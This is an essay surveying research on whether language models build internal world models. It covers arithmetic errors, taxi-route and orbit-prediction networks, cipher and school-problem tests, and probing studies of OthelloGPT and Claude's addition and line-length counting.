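*Artificial Addition*, an online essay, imagines a world where nobody understands arithmetic and calculators use a table of facts that people typed in. A table covering every pair of 20-digit numbers would need about $10^{40}$ entries, so a system that often adds such numbers correctly must be using another method.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave language models 100 random sums for every length from one to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. The models, now older systems, included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them made more mistakes on long numbers than on short ones, although the version of Gemini that could run code did much better than the rest.

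Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude's addition errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model carried from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. In the other, it misaligned the numbers and so added the wrong digits together.

The carrying errors resemble the wrong turns of the driver with the map. If a model has the same chance $p$ of a mistake in every close case, it gets through $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$, and it handles exactly $i$ correctly before its first mistake with probability $p(1-p)^i$. Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with 15 close cases, typically about 75 digits long. The formula often fitted well, and best for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made fewer mistakes in the last close case than it predicts.

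This pattern doesn't show what the models do at each step. They may have a sound method of carrying that they sometimes misapply, or they may only estimate whether a column's sum is large enough to carry, which would also go wrong mostly at sums of 9 and 10. Bie and colleagues lean towards the second view, that the models use "error-prone strategies" and have not found a reliable way to add.

The misalignment errors, by contrast, look more like misreading the sum than an inability to add. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, though nothing about arithmetic makes 21 digits easier than 20. It receives digits in groups of three, so a number of any other length ends with a group of one or two. Grouping can't be the whole explanation for misalignment, because models that receive one digit at a time tended to make more of these errors overall.

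### Knowing and doing

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do with that knowledge on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". She may also lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because her working memory is limited, even though she knows the grammar. But if she can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because she speaks only English, she lacks the knowledge itself.

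Babies show why psychologists need to distinguish not knowing something from failing to act on it. They may drop their favourite toys because they don't know that things fall, or just because they have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed them objects that either rested on a surface or seemed to float. The babies looked longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall.

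Someone can use this distinction to excuse any error. They could insist that the driver with the table knows all 72 routes but that something always stops her from expressing the same 12. To avoid this, they have to identify the obstacle, and then remove it or measure its effect.

Firestone suggests three ways to compare people and machines more fairly. Researchers can give machines human limits, give people the machines' limits, or give each a different task that tests the same ability. His example of limiting people is an experiment he ran with Zhenglong Zhou, using patterns that look meaningless to people but that image-recognition networks confidently label as, for example, a crossword puzzle. The networks had to choose from a fixed set of labels, and when people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Surge AI did something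 similar when it gave people the prompts that GPT-3 had failed.

The method can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. In a study by Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre, all nine image-recognition networks did about as badly as guessing when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still not clearly better than chance after a million examples. Firestone looked for an unfair constraint and found none, because the pictures were simple and people and networks chose between the same two answers.

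Measuring a constraint also shows how many errors it can explain. If the driver with the map gets 4% of one-block trips wrong, slips should spoil about 15 of every 100 four-block trips. If she fails on 50, slips can't be the whole explanation. Slips also can't explain 12 failures that all occur on routes through one closed street. Bie and colleagues tested whether the wording of their request explained the models' errors, but none of the several other wordings they tried made the models much more accurate.

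Extra reasoning time had a much larger effect in Pleiss and colleagues' chess tests, where it eliminated GPT-5's illegal moves on boards reached by random play. This is good evidence that many of the mistakes came from the test conditions rather than from not knowing the rules. Running code is a different kind of help. When Gemini used a short program to add two numbers, the correct sum showed that it could write and use the program, but gave little evidence of whether it could add unaided.

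A fair test also needs a realistic human standard. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against "anthropofabulation", judging other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Few people could write down the sum of two 75-digit numbers from left to right without writing out intermediate steps. Still, if a machine lacks an ability, poor human performance doesn't change that.

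Some people objected that Block's machine would fail if the conversation went on long enough, whereas people could continue forever if they never tired, forgot or died. Block agreed that people probably have this unlimited capacity, but he argued that describing it requires separating the part of the mind that processes language from memory and motivation, and so making claims about what happens inside the mind. Saying that a system is competent but performs badly is also a claim about its mechanism, and it needs evidence beyond a list of good and bad answers.

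### How little one answer shows

Suppose a passenger in the town thinks her driver is equally likely to have the table or the map with slips. Before the closure, the driver fails on a four-block trip. If the missing trips are spread evenly over short and long ones, a driver with the table fails on 17% of four-block trips and a driver with the map on 15%. By Bayes' rule, the passenger should now put the probability of the table at about 53%, only slightly more than the original 50%.

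A failure on a one-block trip is stronger evidence of a table, because the driver with the map gets only 4% of those trips wrong. It raises the probability that the driver has a table to 81%. This is why an absurd answer to an easy question seems so revealing, and Marcus is right to give it more weight than an error on a hard one. But there is still a 19% chance that the driver has the map and slipped. If the driver fails on the same trip again, the probability of a table rises to 99%, so repeating a question can give the passenger more evidence than the original mistake did.

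These figures apply only if the passenger picked the trip without knowing how it would turn out. Someone who took 100 one-block trips with the driver who slips would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure, and could then report only that one. The bathing suit error came from prompts that Davis and Marcus had picked for their difficulty, so it shows that GPT-3 could make such a mistake but is weak evidence about why.

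A correct answer is usually even less informative. One successful one-block trip lowers the probability of the table only from 50% to 46%. If the passenger is deciding between the rule and the map with slips, a success on an ordinary day slightly favours the rule, because the rule never fails on such days. After the closure, a single successful trip from the centre to the junction on the other side of the blocked street rules out the original rule. But it doesn't rule out a table that someone has just updated, so the passenger should ask for several trips that nobody could have prepared for.

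## What language models' errors show

A tester can check every trip in a town with nine junctions but not in a real city, where they can instead compare a system's directions with the public street map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to test whether networks that learn to predict a taxi's next turn also learn the map.

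### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The researchers converted journeys into lists of directions, each giving a start and a destination followed by turns such as north or south-west. They trained networks to predict the next turn without giving them the map, which has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from random walks, and a third from roughly shortest routes. The third did about as well as the first.

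The networks performed very well on the usual measures. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and the first network found the true shortest route on 97% of test trips. None of these trips had appeared in its training data, so a lookup table of whole training trips would not have included them.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Their example is a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. They therefore tested longer stretches of a route. If two routes reach the same junction on the way to the same destination, a driver with a map would allow the same continuations after both, because her options depend on where she is and not on how she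 got there. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 on this test and the random-walk network 0.50.

They also drew the map that the random-walk network's directions implied. Their method added a false street only when no real one fitted the directions. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, they took correct routes and changed directions at random, as often as the network made mistakes. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's errors didn't come from occasionally misreading a sound map.

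Finally, they added detours. With a fixed probability at each step, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had rated least likely, and the network had to continue from there. The table shows how many trips were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest-route network | Random-walk network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% |
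| 50% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

The shortest-route network behaved like the driver with the east-west rule, who makes no mistakes until something forces her off her usual route. The random-walk network handled detours far better, probably because its training routes covered many places that sensible routes avoid. It probably could not have managed so many detours with a map as bad as the one the researchers drew.

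### A driver who loses her place

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk network. They could read the taxi's current junction from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of junctions. They could also usually tell from this activity which junction a given turn would lead to. To check whether the network used this information, they changed its activity to represent a different junction, one move from the destination. For 94% of the junctions they could test, the network then gave the right turn from the new position more than half the time.

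In their account, the network makes errors because it loses track of its position. Its representations of different junctions overlap, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another junction can dominate, and the network gives a turn that is legal there. This usually does no harm, because junctions with the same legal turns have similar representations, and the network can recover by using its recent positions. Most of the illegal turns occur on unfamiliar kinds of trip. Training trips began nine moves from their destination, while half of the trips in the map test needed at least 32.

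This also explains why the comparison with random mistakes was misleading. Random changes imitate a driver who occasionally misreads a sign, but not one who is mistaken about which corner she is on and gives directions that would be correct from where she thinks she is. Vafa and colleagues had ruled out only the first kind of error.

The test with two routes to the same junction has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the network placed both routes at the correct junction in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score could therefore mean that the rest of the trip was hard, rather than that the network had confused the two routes.

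Their explanation is less complete for detours. When they kept strengthening the signal for the true position, they removed about two thirds of the failures on ordinary trips, raising the share without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. They removed only about a quarter of the failures on trips with detours, where success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

The 2024 conclusion is much better supported for the shortest-route network. The same methods could reliably read that network's position at only 12.7% of junctions. The network found excellent routes without much of a map, as Marcus would expect of a system trained only to predict. The random-walk network supports Alexander's view that prediction can produce a world model without anyone adding one. It also shows why it is risky to infer, as Marcus does with chatbots, that a system has no internal record because its answers are inconsistent.

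Later networks made fewer of these errors. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers helped substantially but widening them hardly helped. Its test trips did not require much longer planning than its training trips. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a deep, narrow network about a seventeenth the size of the original completed 96.7% of the harder trips without an illegal turn.

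These networks were trained only on taxi routes. Vafa and colleagues also gave general language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 on the same scale. GPT-4 is now old, and the taxi results are a reason not to treat this score as a direct measure of what the model represented.

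Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, invented a game called FLUX with rules written in English. Programs that received an explicit record of the game's state won about 79% of the time, while language models that worked from text won 11%. The language models' errors included making illegal moves and losing track of the state. But the programs had trained on the game, so the gap may be due to practice as well as to the record.

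### Orbits without forces

Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained why with his law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that could predict orbits as well as Kepler had also learned something like Newton's law.

Researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then gave it some examples of the force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. If it already represented masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough, but its force predictions were poor.

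To see what rule the network might be following, they used software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses, divided by the square of the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The software found five different formulas in five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was

$$F \propto \sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

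When a simple program with access to the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions instead, the software recovered Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics.

A planet's path around a much heavier sun may not be enough to work out the force, because the planet's own mass hardly affects the path. To allow for this, the researchers gave the network two of the true forces for each test system, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

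*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that retraining a network to test it can corrupt what it has learned about physics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to the term "foundation model", which usually means a large system with many uses. The network in that study had 109 million parameters and was trained only on orbits.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on general language models. For each of five solar systems, they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other moments were poor. These models can state Newton's law, but the prompt called the forces only "outcomes", so the models had to identify which law applied. This resembles the difficulty of students who solved a problem about water from a hose but failed the same problem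 about a steel ball.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a more basic cause for the orbit network's failure. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones, and the network learned only roughly how they were arranged. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

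Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding some random error to make the networks tolerate their own mistakes. The networks learned different things depending on how many earlier positions they were given. With 100 positions, a network's activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the forces less well. With only two, a network's activity encoded the forces almost perfectly. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because over a short interval the last two determine the next one. The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions.

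An ellipse describes a planet's path compactly, and a system can use it to predict one position after another, so it is not a jumble of heuristics. Liu and colleagues call it a Keplerian world model, though they think real understanding also requires the law behind the path. That standard is demanding. Kepler did not know the law, so he would not have met it, and neither would most people who can catch a ball.

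The orbit studies therefore don't show that training a network to predict leaves it without a world model. They weaken Alexander's argument about the tiger, though, because whatever best predicts a network's particular data may not help with a different question. If a passing star pushed the planet off course, the old ellipse would no longer describe its path, but Newton's law would still apply.

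### Likely answers and unlikely ones

*Embers of Autoregression*, by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, argues that because language models are trained to predict text, we should expect them to make more errors when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task.

The clearest example in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) is a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Decoding takes the same steps for any message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of likely sentences correctly and only 13% of unlikely ones. The model sometimes replaced the message with a well-known saying, such as "We are what we repeatedly do." One test used sentences with a small change that made them less natural, such as "That's our way of thanking and what we base our work on", where a reader expects "thinking".

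*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used shift ciphers to separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty. A shift of 13 takes many steps to decode, but it is common online because people use it to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers. A shift of 12 takes slightly fewer steps but is much rarer. When models wrote out their steps, their accuracy depended on how common the shift was, how likely the decoded message was, and how many steps the shift took. The study concluded that the models combined memory with real, though unreliable, reasoning.

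Reasoning models reduced the effect without removing it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, which decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. It also tended to use more tokens on the unlikely ones. These results are now dated, but they show that extra reasoning helped in the cases where memory was least useful.

The effect of likelihood is weaker evidence for Marcus than it seems, because a system that has learned the procedure but applies it unreliably should also take into account how likely each message is. Only a system that applied the procedure perfectly could ignore likelihood. Suppose the correct word is "thanking", and the system's decoding favours it over "thinking" by 9 to 1, but "thinking" is 100 times more common in that sentence. By Bayes' rule, the odds are then about 11 to 1 in favour of "thinking", so the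 system would be right to choose it even though it is the wrong word.

People do something similar when they overlook a misprint, but a careful person would check the letter again, and nothing about this cipher is uncertain. The results are therefore good evidence that the model's procedure was unreliable. They do little to show that it had no procedure, since a model that only recalled familiar sentences would hardly have got 47% of the least likely messages right.

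### School problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested the effect of familiarity on language models by changing the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. They wrote 50 versions each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection. Someone who understands a problem about Sophie's 31 blocks should also be able to solve it with a different name and number.

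Several smaller models did noticeably worse on the new versions. GPT-4o hardly changed, with 94.9% on the new versions and 95% on the originals. Its score varied by about two points from one set of versions to another, but chance alone would produce about that much variation. For a model that solves 95% of problems, the expected spread across sets of 100 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{100}} \approx 0.022$$

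or 2.2 points. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model had memorised the originals.

The more striking test added a remark that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. With such remarks, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to about 63%. The accuracy of o1-preview, a reasoning model, fell to about 77%, a drop little more than half as large. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

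A model that represented the kiwis as objects in a basket would probably not subtract the five small ones. But school problems rarely include an irrelevant number, so a pupil might well think the small ones don't count. The study didn't test pupils on these problems, so we can't compare their errors with the models' errors.

Schoolchildren follow similar rules. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told children that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 children aged about seven to nine, 76 calculated an age from the numbers. They presumably knew that you can't work out a man's age by counting animals, but they didn't use that knowledge and instead followed a rule for school arithmetic, "do something with all the numbers".

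The kiwi test is therefore good evidence that the models used a heuristic on those problems. It can't show whether they also had a better way to represent the situation.

### Hard contests and easy questions

The unevenness Tenenbaum describes is harder to reconcile with Alexander's view. GPT-5.2 did better on the AIME than on the contest for third and fourth graders, the reverse of what one would expect from people. Similarly, the early reasoning model o1 scored as high as the top 0.1% of American students on the AIME in December 2024, but could not successfully play noughts and crosses.

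If a weak mind uses the same process as a strong one, only less well, it should master the children's contest before the AIME. The result is some evidence against treating language models as people at an earlier stage of development. It is weaker evidence about world models. A competition problem usually states everything the solver needs in words and symbols, and there are decades of published examples to learn from. Contests for young children often use pictures, and if this one did, the model may have misread a drawing rather than failed to reason about it. A score under 75% also means little without the children's own scores, because contest problems are meant to be hard for the children who take them.

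Everyday questions avoid some of these difficulties. A popular example in early 2026 was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 or 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed. *BrainBench* (2026) describes a test by the company Opper AI in which most of 53 models recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), published in July, gives replies from Gemini and DeepSeek that make the same mistake. One reply suggests that the only reason to drive would be difficulty walking.

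The mistake resembles the one about the bathing suit, but changes to the prompt reveal more about its cause. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions. The model was wrong every time when given only the question, right 30% of the time when the prompt described the car and where it was parked, and right 85% of the time when the prompt instead told it to set out the situation, task, action and result.

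An instruction to state the task couldn't have supplied a missing fact about cars, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed, even though twenty failures in a row would normally suggest otherwise. It seems to have followed a rule such as "walk if the distance is short" before considering what the trip was for. People make the same kind of mistake when they draw a bicycle chain around both wheels.

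Alexander could compare this with adults who aren't concentrating. Marcus could point out that a useful model of the trip would include the car without special instructions. He could also cite a follow-up on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instructions produced the right answer in 100 of 100 trials on their own. When they were placed inside two longer prompts, like those companies use in their products, they produced it in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with the other. This is the sensitivity to context that Marcus complains about. Both studies used a single question, so they can't show how common such failures are.

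How people do on such questions also matters, as Surge AI's experiment with the lawyer showed. SimpleBench, an earlier set of everyday trick questions, includes a human score. In its first results, in 2024, nine people averaged 83.7%, and the best model, o1-preview, got 41.7%. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%, narrowing the gap from 42 points to about 7 on a test designed to expose these failures. Nine people are too few for a precise comparison, but they too got about one question in six wrong.

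### Errors that people share

Marcus recommended looking at particular errors to judge whether a program is a good model of human thought. One such comparison uses arguments whose conclusions are hard to believe. Suppose that no nutritious things are cheap and that some vitamin tablets are cheap. It follows that some vitamin tablets are not nutritious, but many people reject the argument because they don't believe the conclusion. They also accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although that is true.

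Jonathan Evans and colleagues measured this effect in 1983. People accepted valid arguments 89% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 56% when it wasn't. For invalid arguments, the figures were 71% and 10%.

Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues tested language models on logical arguments in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). Like people, the models, which are now several generations old, reasoned better when the logical answer agreed with what people believe. In a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule, both people and models generally did better when the rule was realistic than when it was arbitrary. The models' confidence in their answers was also related to how long people took to respond.

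These results support Alexander's comparison between people and models, and they make it hard to argue that reasoning badly about unbelievable content shows the lack of an ability that people have. But the models learned from text written by people with the same bias, so they may have learned which conclusions people accept without sharing the process that leads people to accept them.

We also can't tell from the effect whether people use heuristics or world models. On one account, people judge only whether the conclusion sounds true. On another, they imagine a situation in which the premises hold, and search for a counterexample only if they dislike the conclusion. Both accounts predict that people will accept the argument about cigarettes.

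Language models resemble people less in their judgements of physical scenes. Tenenbaum cites a 2025 study in which Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues showed pictures of block towers to language models that can process images. The models could name the colours of the blocks, but had trouble matching people's judgements about whether a tower was stable. People write a great deal about cigarettes and vitamins but very little about how likely a particular tower is to fall. So if a model made the same mistakes as people about new towers, or about the pink ball and the cannonball, it would be much less likely to have copied those mistakes from text.

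## What is found inside the networks

Block's machine showed that we can't tell how a system produces its answers from the answers alone. Researchers mostly have to infer what happens in a person's head from behaviour. With a neural network, they can record every number it computes and change any of them while it runs, but working out what the numbers stand for is hard.

### Reading a network's activity

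A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, and these lists are the model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact off this activity. To check whether the activity encodes where the clothes are in the dry cleaner's example, researchers could write thousands of similar stories, run them through the model, train a probe to predict from the activity where the clothes are at the end of each story, and then test it on new stories.

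An accurate probe doesn't necessarily show that the network keeps track of the clothes. If each story names only one shop, the probe can succeed by detecting that name. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds that a powerful probe can learn to work out the answer itself, and that even an untrained network with random connections passes on much of its input. Garg therefore places each score between a floor, which simple features of the input would already give, and a ceiling, the best score that the whole input allows:

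$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A score of 0.6 covers only a quarter of the possible gain if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, but six sevenths of it if the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.7. Garg re-examined four influential claims about what language models represent and found that some held up, while the input text largely explained others.

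Even information that a network has computed may play no part in its answers. To find out whether a network uses the information a probe reads from its activity, researchers change that activity and check whether the answers change to match, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's position.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a thought experiment in which an animal calls out moves, nearly all of them legal, in your game of Othello. You then discover that it has a grid of two sorts of seeds showing the exact position. Finding the grid is like training a successful probe. You could test whether the animal relies on the grid by swapping one seed for the other sort and checking whether its next calls fit the altered position.

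### A board from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change several squares that a written record of the game doesn't list.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules, a picture of the board, or any indication that C4, for example, is next to B4. In new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained a second network without any games that begin with one of the four possible first moves. The second network's error rate was still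 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 25% for probes of an untrained network. But these probes were small neural networks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probes, rather than the Othello network, had worked out the board. Linear probes, which only add up the network's activity with fixed weights, got more than 20% of squares wrong.

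The edits were more convincing. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's preferred moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of moves wrongly included or left out from 2.68 to 0.12. The average was even lower, 0.06, for altered boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have been recalling what people play in such positions.

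Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the same network. The network's activity records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe can't easily read "black" from this, because black is "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. The best linear probe trained to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" got 99.6% of them right. Such a simple probe could hardly have computed the board state itself. The researchers could also change a disc's owner in the network's representation of the board by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activity in each layer, which worked about as well as the earlier, more complicated edits.

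This is good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, but it doesn't always depend on it. Nanda and colleagues often found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Towards the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a rule of thumb may be enough. Editing the represented board still changed the network's choices in these late positions, which suggests that it combines the board with shortcuts.

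The network's errors also increase late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability it gives to illegal moves, which rose to 7.1% by the 58th move. They could also detect illegal moves inserted into a game by measuring how much the network's activity changed from one move to the next. A random illegal move scored higher on this measure than a random legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% after they converted the activity into a different form. They did not test whether the network uses this signal.

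What the network learned also depended on its training games. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of network on about 110,000 championship games, and its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. The best probes got 9.4% of squares wrong. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa's group found that this network could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another, even though both led to the same board. Most of its games became invalid when the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones. Taxi networks trained on random routes likewise produced better maps than those trained on sensible routes.

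### Many small rules

A conventional program would start with the opening position and compute each new board from the previous one. The Othello network can't do this, because each step would need another layer, and it has eight layers for up to 60 moves. It has to work out much of the board in parallel.

Researchers who analysed the network in 2024 found many overlapping local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, a single unit of the network, that follows one such rule. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is right if the opponent has just captured along that row, but it can be wrong if the capture was along another line, and other rules then have to correct it. The finished board is right more than 99% of the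 time, even though some of the rules are unreliable.

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a short decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In a layer that helps to choose legal moves, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of 2,048 neurons well. Replacing these neurons and similar ones in other layers with their trees hardly affected the network's accuracy, but removing the neurons reduced it sharply.

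They also switched off the neurons that respond when a particular line makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability by at least 90% in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different line made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but other parts of the network must contribute too, since most moves kept more than a tenth of their probability. Singh and colleagues also cite work on circuits that update who owns each disc after each move without following such rules.

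*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that the network's activity for "B4 is mine" can be broken down into a part for the square, a part for the owner and a shared operation that combines them. The separate probes for all the squares could be recovered from these parts, and the parts for the squares were arranged in a way that reflected the layout of the board. So the network represents the board in a regular format, with places and values, even if the rules that compute it are a jumble.

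The result also holds when networks learn more than one set of rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on a mixture of Othello variants and found that linear probes could read the board in each variant. Mixing the games reduced the networks' prediction accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

### Two routes to one sum

The Othello networks were trained only on Othello, but researchers have also looked inside language models trained on ordinary text. Addition is one of the best-studied cases. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that several such models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics. For example, a neuron may respond when one of the numbers, or the answer, falls within a certain range, and raise the probability of every answer that fits. Each heuristic leaves many possible answers, but together they usually favour the right one. The researchers concluded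 that the models had neither memorised the sums nor learned a general procedure.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer from the rough size of the two numbers. Another works out the last digit using something like a small lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Suppose the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97. Only one number in that range has the right last digit:

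$$\{88, 89, \ldots, 97\} \cap \{\ldots, 75, 85, 95, 105, \ldots\} = \{95\}$$

Any ten consecutive numbers contain exactly one that ends in 5, so combining the estimate with the last digit gives the exact answer as long as the estimated range contains it. If the first path gave 78 to 87 instead, the model would answer 85, as would someone who forgot to carry the 1.

When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the researchers had seen a different process inside it. Presumably the model had learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of it, and had learned to do addition separately. Its account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reasons. A similar separation between explaining and doing may help explain how ChatGPT could state that a queen can't jump over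 a knight and then make that move.

A child who has learned the schoolbook method still has to remember that 6 plus 9 is 15, so the lookup table for last digits does not by itself show that the model merely memorises. Unlike someone who has memorised whole sums, the child can use this fact in any sum that needs it. Claude can do this to some extent. The Anthropic researchers found that the same component for 6 and 9 was active in texts with no written sum, such as a list of journal articles where the year had to match the volume number.

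The addition studies are better evidence about procedures than about world models. A network could add by an untidy method and still accurately track where the clothes are, just as a person who is bad at arithmetic can.

### Counting characters and placing objects

Another Anthropic study, from 2025, is closer to the question of records. In text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to predict where each line will end. Suppose the lines can hold 80 characters, the current one has 74, and the next word is "cleaner". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 82 characters, so the word has to go on the next line. A person can see this on the page, but Claude receives a sequence of tokens of different lengths, so it needs to keep a running count.

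In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander describes what researchers found about how Claude counts the characters in a line of text. Claude represents the count as a position along a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space. To find out how much room is left in the line, it in effect rotates one curve against another. This is a compromise between two other methods. The simplest, a separate signal for every possible count, would take 100 signals for a line of 100 characters. A single signal that grew with the count could replace them all, but the network couldn't adjust it finely enough or easily compare it with the width of the line.

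The researchers changed the activity and confirmed that Claude uses this count. They also found that certain strings of characters could disrupt the count, much as an optical illusion makes people misjudge length. The count is a small state representation, comparable to the ant's estimate of how far it has walked. It shows that training a general language model to predict text can produce a running record that nobody designed. However, it covers only one line of text and is much simpler than a representation of a courtroom would be.

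The evidence about space is broader but weaker. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They gave the model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and trained linear probes to read the relation between the objects from the model's internal activity. The probes were almost perfect, but the sentences state the relation, so the baseline they have to beat by Garg's standard is very high.

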